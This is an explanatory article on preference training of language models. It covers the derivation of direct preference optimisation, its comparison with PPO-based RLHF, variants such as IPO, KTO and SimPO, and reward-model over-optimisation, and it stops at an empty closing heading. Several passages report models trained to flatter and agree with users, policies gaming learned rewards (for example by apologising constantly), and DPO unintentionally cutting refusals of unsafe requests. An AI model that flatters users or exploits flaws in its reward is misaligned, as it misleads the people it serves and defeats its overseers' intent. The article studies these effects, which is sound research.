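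The extra training also made the models wordier and more inclined to flatter users, agree with them and seek a relationship with them. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations of a few minutes, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the traits' longer-term effects. Participants were more favourable to being asked directly about their preferences than to having a system infer them from demographics, chat history or a psychological profile.

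## How does direct preference optimisation work?

InstructGPT's developers fitted a reward model to their annotators' comparisons, then trained the policy against it with PPO. The PPO stage is cumbersome because it involves four models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and the policy has to keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to avoid this stage.

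DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Like RLHF, it aims for a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The derivation first finds a formula for the best policy under a given reward, then rearranges it to find the reward for which a given policy is best.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

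average over answers y from π of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. This is InstructGPT's objective without the term for pretraining text. Dividing it by β and reversing the sign gives an equivalent problem, which is to minimise the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Any number is the logarithm of its own exponential, so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

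log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The average of this would be a KL divergence if the bottom of the fraction were a probability distribution. It usually isn't, because its values for all the possible answers don't add up to 1. We can fix this by dividing each value by the total,

Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

which gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

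The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Changing the policy doesn't change Z(x), so only the divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier researchers with this result.

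Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products add up to Z = 2.15, and dividing each of them by this total gives the last column.

The best policy doesn't always choose C, even though C has the highest reward. Always choosing C would give a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for a net result of −0.30. Staying with the reference model gives a net result of 0.5, with no penalty. The policy in the table has an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, for a net result of about 0.77, the highest of any policy.

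The balance depends on β. With β at 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. With β at 10, they become 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to their starting values.

### From the policy back to the reward

Developers can't calculate the best policy for a language model directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers of just 20 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by approaching the best policy through trial and error.

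Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

We can check this on the example. The best policy makes B about 1.26 times as likely as the reference model does, and log(1.26) is 0.23. Adding log(2.15), which is 0.77, gives B's reward of 1. For A, the two terms are −0.77 and 0.77, which add up to 0.

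This formula still contains Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for every answer to it, so it cancels in the subtraction:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × log( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β × log( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) )

In the example, the log-ratios for C and B are 1.23 and 0.23. They differ by 1, as do the rewards, so we can apply the Bradley-Terry model without calculating Z. It predicts that annotators will prefer C to B 73% of the time.

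β × log Z(x) is therefore just another constant that developers could add to every score without changing the Bradley-Terry predictions.

### The loss

Every policy now has an implicit reward, β times the log of its probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability. DPO puts that implicit reward into the penalty that developers already used to fit reward models. For one comparison, the loss is

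loss = −log( sigmoid( β × log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β × log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ) )

Training adjusts the policy to lower the average of this loss over all the comparisons. Each comparison requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the reference model. A language model provides these directly, since an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

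The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 2, making the chosen answer about 2.7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. If β is 0.1, the margin is now 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the loss has fallen to −log(0.574), or 0.554.

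The loss has no separate KL penalty, but β still controls how far the policy moves. If annotators prefer one answer 73% of the time, the margin should be 1. That margin requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, but a gap of only 1 when β is 1, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, although both answers would have become less likely. The lost probability would have gone to other answers, which annotators may never have seen. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows a training run on a small open model in which the margin widens while the chosen answers' probability gradually falls.

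Other researchers were trying to do without reinforcement learning at about this time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes one such method, SLiC-HF, which trains the policy to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin. Its designers picked that margin as a setting, whereas DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective.

### What each training step does

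A training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × w × ( ∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x) )

where ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction that raises the quantity after it fastest. The bracket therefore makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The weight w sets the size of the step:

w = sigmoid( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

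At the start of training, w is 0.5 for every pair. In the worked example it has fallen to 0.43. If the rejected answer's implicit reward were 3 points higher than the chosen answer's, w would be 0.95, and if it were 3 points lower, w would be 0.05. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly and little to those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The reference model is fixed, so its probabilities drop out of the bracket and appear only in the weight. Without the weight, nothing would keep the policy near its starting point. An answer's log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that pushes it down at a constant rate would keep doing so indefinitely.

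Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, called unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without using a reference model. When they asked the trained model to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, it wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. They found its output on summaries and dialogue so meaningless that they left the method out of those comparisons.

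The weight has a drawback when annotators make mistakes. If an annotator accidentally picks the worse answer, the policy will probably rank the pair the opposite way, so the pair gets a high weight. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in 2017, but DPO's standard loss does not.

### Training in practice

In the basic recipe, developers sample two answers to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model, ask annotators which is better, and train on these preferences with the same model as the reference. Many developers would rather reuse a public dataset, whose answers may come from a model they don't have. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the dataset's chosen answers and using that model as the reference, so that the answers are at least fairly likely under it.

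The loss takes only a few lines of code. The researchers' default settings were a β of 0.1, 64 comparisons per batch and a learning rate of one millionth. The learning rate scales the size of every training step. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after people had worked out suitable data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". He dates its uptake to about the autumn of 2023, some months after the paper appeared in May.

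*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classifies DPO as offline reinforcement learning because it learns from a fixed set of answers and never tries new ones. This saves a lot of computation, but unlike with PPO, the policy can't discover a better kind of answer and be rewarded for it. In the 2017 experiments, training on a fixed set of comparisons produced endless rallies in Pong. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model starts from a much better position than a random policy, but annotators still never see the answers it learns to write during DPO training.

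### What the equivalence theorem proves

Rafailov and colleagues group together reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. The functions in a group predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds. The researchers prove that every group contains exactly one function of the form β × log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β × log Z(x) from any reward function in the group gives this function.

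DPO's formula for the reward can therefore express anything that an ordinary reward model could. The theorem requires only that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Further conditions are needed to guarantee that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy.

One condition is that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) express this as a requirement that, for any three answers, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to zero. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must therefore prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. No set of scores can then fit all three preferences, even though the majority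 preferences consistently rank A first and C last. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model doesn't remove this error. An ordinary reward model has the same limitation, since it also predicts preferences from differences between scores.

Another condition is that training finds the exact optimum. The derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, but a real network can produce only some of them, and training may not find the best of those. According to Wills and colleagues, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that a restricted set of policies can leave DPO unable to express the reward behind people's choices, even when those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. PPO doesn't reach the exact optimum either, so the two methods can produce different policies in practice.

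DPO also requires enough data. If 100 annotators judge a pair and 73 choose A, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1. If only one annotator judges it and chooses A, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. Comparisons also cover only a tiny share of possible answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats this as the central risk for both RLHF and DPO, since strong training can move the policy towards answers about which the comparisons provide little information.

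Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation also assumes the best policy always makes the preferred answer more likely than the alternative, which can fail if the reference model strongly favours the alternative. In the three-answer example, people prefer C to B 73% of the time, but the best policy still gives B a higher probability because B was three times as likely as C under the reference model.

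However, the derivation doesn't need this assumption. It only requires the policy's ratios to the reference model to match the rewards, so with a poor reference model, a policy can satisfy the objective and still usually give the answer that people like less. RLHF shares this weakness. With the same reward and β, it also has π* as its optimum, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it too can end up favouring the wrong answer.

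### Sentiment and summaries

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task that had a known reward. The policy continued the opening words of film reviews, and an automatic classifier scored how positive the result was. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They used the classifier's scores to choose the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening, so they needed no human judgements.

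Rafailov et al. (2023) did 22 training runs across several methods and settings, regularly measuring each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They measured both because a slightly higher reward isn't clearly better if the policy has drifted much further to get it. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's true score instead of a reward model's estimate. Since the two methods have the same objective, PPO's shortfall in that test must come from poorer optimisation, not from a faulty reward model. However, the task was simple and the model was small even for 2023.

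For summarisation, the researchers used the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained GPT-J, the largest model in the study, which has 6 billion parameters compared with InstructGPT's 175 billion. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged whether each summary was better than the human-written one.

At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. At higher temperatures, which add randomness, PPO's win rate could drop to that of GPT-J with no extra training, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant improvement, so the rejected summaries contributed useful information.

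The researchers then tested the same DPO and PPO policies on news articles, a kind of text that neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, so DPO kept its lead.

### Checking GPT-4 against people

A win rate from GPT-4 is useful only if people would make similar choices, so the researchers asked 25 volunteers to compare summaries. The volunteers were students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, the researchers' own university, and most worked in computer science.

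The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed 65% of the time. If every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the 58% would be about six percentage points either way, but it is somewhat wider because two judgements of the same pair are not independent. The result therefore slightly favours DPO.

GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other, but its choice between DPO and PPO depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time, which put PPO ahead. Adding a few words to ask for concision raised the figure to 54%, which put DPO ahead. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because they had noticed that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people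 did. That was reasonable, since the second prompt brought GPT-4's result closer to the human figure.

### Dialogue

The last experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen replies and then trained it with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the chosen replies.

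DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those replies. It did about as well as generating 128 answers to every question and keeping the one a reward model scores highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

The comparison with PPO is much weaker in the dialogue experiment. The researchers didn't train their own PPO model. They took a public one trained on the same data, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it do better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. Instead, they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. The experiment shows that DPO can learn from real conversations, but not that it beats a well-trained PPO model.

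The dataset's chosen replies were also fairly easy to improve on. When a user asked what 7 plus 2 is, the chosen reply was 11. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the reply of 11, calling it direct and accurate.

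## Does direct preference optimisation match reinforcement learning?

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy in theory, but the proof assumes unlimited comparisons, while developers have a fixed set, often with one label per pair. When researchers trained models both ways on the same comparisons, PPO usually did better, by less than a point on average in a broad test of a chat assistant and by much more on programming contests. The size of the gap depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO and on which model wrote the answers that DPO learned from.

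### Training both ways on the same comparisons

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in a broad and fairly even test. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, which used a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. They used at most 60,908 comparisons from each dataset and tested the trained models on 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

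| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead was 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, perhaps because the PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which made both models less safe but lowered the DPO model's score more. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

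The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, the DPO models' averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO has a separate reward model, which developers can improve without collecting new comparisons. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one, the best PPO average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics. PPO also has more ways to go wrong. In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, one PPO run with a broader mix of prompts averaged 58.9, below the 61.3 that the model had scored before any preference training. (The researchers write that DPO did better than PPO in this follow-up, but their results put PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1 when both used the standard prompts.)

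Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger gaps. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the answers. It preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. They also trained Code Llama 34B on programming-contest problems. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the researchers submitted up to ten that passed the public tests. The model solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code.

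The programming result is weak evidence about learning from people, because the feedback came from test cases. The model trained with PPO received rewards for programs it wrote during training, while the model trained with DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. PPO didn't always help. On another programming benchmark, APPS, a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

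PPO's results depended heavily on tuning. With a basic version of PPO, the 34-billion-parameter model's score on those introductory problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues brought it back to 38.1% by putting the advantages on a common scale. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. A team that had tested only the basic version would have concluded that PPO was harmful, and some of DPO's early wins over PPO may also be due to poor tuning of PPO.

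### When every label favours one answer

Suppose annotators always prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can predict a preference of 100% only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β. Never producing B adds only a finite KL penalty, which can't offset an infinite difference in reward.

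Unanimous labels are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. Even if 80% of people prefer A, three annotators chosen at random will all pick it about half the time. When they do, DPO will keep widening the gap between A and the other response for as long as training continues.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model that fit the labels perfectly would also give infinite rewards. In practice, reward models don't fit the labels that closely, partly because developers regularise them, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early.

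Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Instead of a Bradley-Terry score, IPO uses the probability that an answer wins a comparison, which can't exceed 1. Its loss for one comparison is

loss = ( log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ plays the role of β. The loss is zero when the gap between the two log-ratios is exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises if the gap becomes wider or narrower. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5.

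The next table shows the gap that minimises each method's average loss on a pair that many annotators have judged, with β and τ both set to 0.1.

| Annotators preferring A | Best gap for DPO | Best gap for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Because IPO's target is fixed, it can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. With a target of 5, this happens whenever the reference model makes the rejected answer more than about 148 times as likely as the chosen one. That ratio isn't extreme for answers of a few hundred tokens, because each answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

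IPO also limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that each probability can still move far from the reference model's.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, the margin (β times this gap) is 0.3 whether the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 5, or the chosen answer's rises by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 2. In the first case, other answers gain the probability that the chosen one loses.

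In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the chosen answers' probability "likelihood displacement". It does no harm if the answers that become more likely are just as good, such as paraphrases of the chosen one. To see what else could become more likely, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

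Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have related lists. Training on a pair pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's. In a much simplified example, "Yes" is at +1 on a scale of agreement, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −1.2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +0.2, so training pushes the model towards agreement and makes "Yes" more likely.

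The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and preferred refusals to non-refusals, using a reward model to break ties. Since the model already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate fell similarly on held-out requests.

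To find the pairs responsible, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen answer also prevented the fall but improved refusals less. Switching from DPO to IPO did not solve the problem. Still, DPO often improves general instruction-following, so the researchers think displacement is probably harmless in many of those cases. The danger is greatest when both answers are nearly the same and the opposite answer would be harmful.

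PPO has some protection against favouring answers that no annotator has compared, because the policy generates answers during training and the KL penalty applies to all of them. In a toy problem with eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 11% to 23%. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncompared answers, but the KL penalty kept their probability low.

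### KTO and SimPO

Other researchers have changed the data that the loss function needs. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *MR-Align* (2025) explains that KTO's loss function measures each answer's gain or loss against a baseline and handles good and bad answers separately, so the two groups can differ in size. *KTO* (2024) reports results that match or beat methods that need pairs.

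SimPO removes the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives its implicit reward as

β × log π(y|x) / number of tokens in y

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long answer from getting a low reward just because it is long. SimPO also requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin, which it subtracts inside the sigmoid, much as Meta did when it fitted reward models for Llama 2.

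*SimPO* (2024) claims consistent gains over earlier methods, but the differences can be small. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several of these methods, SimPO's win rate on a benchmark of difficult user requests was 30%, compared with about 29% for DPO and about 33% for their own variant.

### Does it help to use the model's own answers?

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, therefore used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the answers. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed dataset. For online training, it generated new pairs of answers as it learned, and a preference model fitted to the same dataset chose the better answer in each pair. An 11-billion-parameter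 model was used in place of human raters, both to label the original data and to judge the finished policies.

Across four datasets, online training generally gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best results were also better, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. Both kinds of training made the policy worse if they went on too long.

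Tang and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the gap:

- **Variety.** They saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline on the result. This helped little on most of the datasets.
- **Quality.** Training offline on pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers, gave only a slight improvement over the starting model.
- **Size.** Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

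The most helpful change was to draw at least one answer in each pair from the starting model. A model probably learns little about improving the answers it does write from comparing two that it would almost never write. Offline policies also became better than online ones at picking the preferred answer in the original dataset, but they wrote worse answers. The experiments used fairly small models and a simulated judge, so the size of the gap may differ for current assistants.

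Developers can bring DPO closer to online training by working in rounds. They sample answers from the latest model, have people or a reward model compare them, train with DPO and repeat. Xu and colleagues tried this on a dataset of comparisons about safety. Starting from a Llama 2 model that had never trained on this dataset, ordinary DPO produced 55.4% safe answers, while PPO produced 99.5%. First fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. When the team instead sampled new answers from this fine-tuned model and labelled them with a reward model, one round of DPO reached 86.7% and two reached 99.7%. The answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

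Even with repeated rounds of DPO and nearly perfect labels from test cases, Code Llama 34B got worse at programming. It solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, down from 38.6% before this training, compared with 44.4% after PPO. Training on a model's own new answers does not prevent likelihood displacement either, since the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment came from the model they were training.

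### Why Llama 3 used DPO

Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes repeated rounds of training. In each round, Meta generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, a method called rejection sampling. It fine-tuned the model on these answers and other data, then applied DPO, mainly to the newest comparisons. The best models from earlier rounds had written the answers in those comparisons, so the data stayed close to what the model being trained would produce. Meta also added a safeguard to stop the preferred answers in these comparisons from becoming less likely.

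Llama 3's training therefore still involved a reward model and a steady supply of new comparisons, but it avoided PPO's compute-heavy loop of generating and scoring answers during training. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, reports that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. This conflicts with the experiments by Xu's and Ivison's teams, but Meta had much larger models and fresher data than most DPO users have. It was also choosing a method for its own product, where cost mattered, rather than running a controlled experiment.

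Smaller teams adopted DPO because it is easy to implement. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with it, and the later open recipes Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 kept a DPO stage. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely used approach to preference-based alignment.

### When each method does better

PPO is the better choice when the model needs to find kinds of answers missing from the comparisons, and when developers have a reward they can trust, such as good tests for code. It also requires skill and money. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts its training cost at four to eight times that of the direct methods.

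DPO works best with accurate, varied comparisons between answers that the current model could plausibly write. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that practitioners usually apply it to models that are already fairly well aligned, because wrong labels can distort the policy.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of their datasets. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites them as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data is good, which their results don't quite support. But DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any other dataset by at least 2.3 points, so a team building a general chat assistant on a limited budget would probably gain more from better comparison data than from switching to PPO.

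## What happens when a model is optimised too far against a learned reward?

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against the same reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the reference model improved. Those that moved further earned higher scores from the reward model, but annotators liked their summaries less. Eventually the scores became negatively correlated with annotators' preferences, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

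The curve comes from an earlier reward model than the one used for the study's main results, but the final one also did well on ordinary tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the largest version scored the original higher 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other.

Those tests used fairly normal summaries, and a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like the ones annotators compared. Scores for very different answers may be too high or too low. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour responses containing apologies. That error matters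 little while few answers contain an apology, but training on those scores rewards the policy for apologising constantly.

Over-optimisation also happens with rewards that aren't learned. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised summaries for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### A reward model in place of people

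Measuring such a curve precisely takes a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

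They optimised with PPO, in most cases without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest.

Best-of-n sampling still changes how likely each answer is to reach the user. If an answer outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers, selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this over the selected answers gives

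KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84. It assumes that the policy never writes the same answer twice, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats it as an upper bound.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple formula for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

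reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting policy scores 0. The researchers fitted α and β to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β × e^(α/β − 1). Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own.

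The next table applies the best-of-n formula with made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the possible gain, while sampling 60,000 is worse than sampling 16.

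Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, since PPO moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the quality of its answers. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

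### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would make its scores too optimistic. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, that both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that they vary equally. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an average true quality of 1, and the other point is luck. More generally, the expected quality is

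proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Random error in the proxy would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so it can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

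In their interpretation, random error makes α smaller than the rate at which the proxy score rises, and β mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar answers.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies.

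More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially better result. The researchers didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) identifies as a gap in the study.

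Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At any given divergence from the starting policy, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, though the penalty allowed a higher proxy score. Its effect was much like stopping training early. The penalty is still useful, since Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote gibberish without one, but it only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point and doesn't make the reward model more accurate. The researchers warn that the gold-score result may depend heavily on their training settings.

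### What the gold model leaves out

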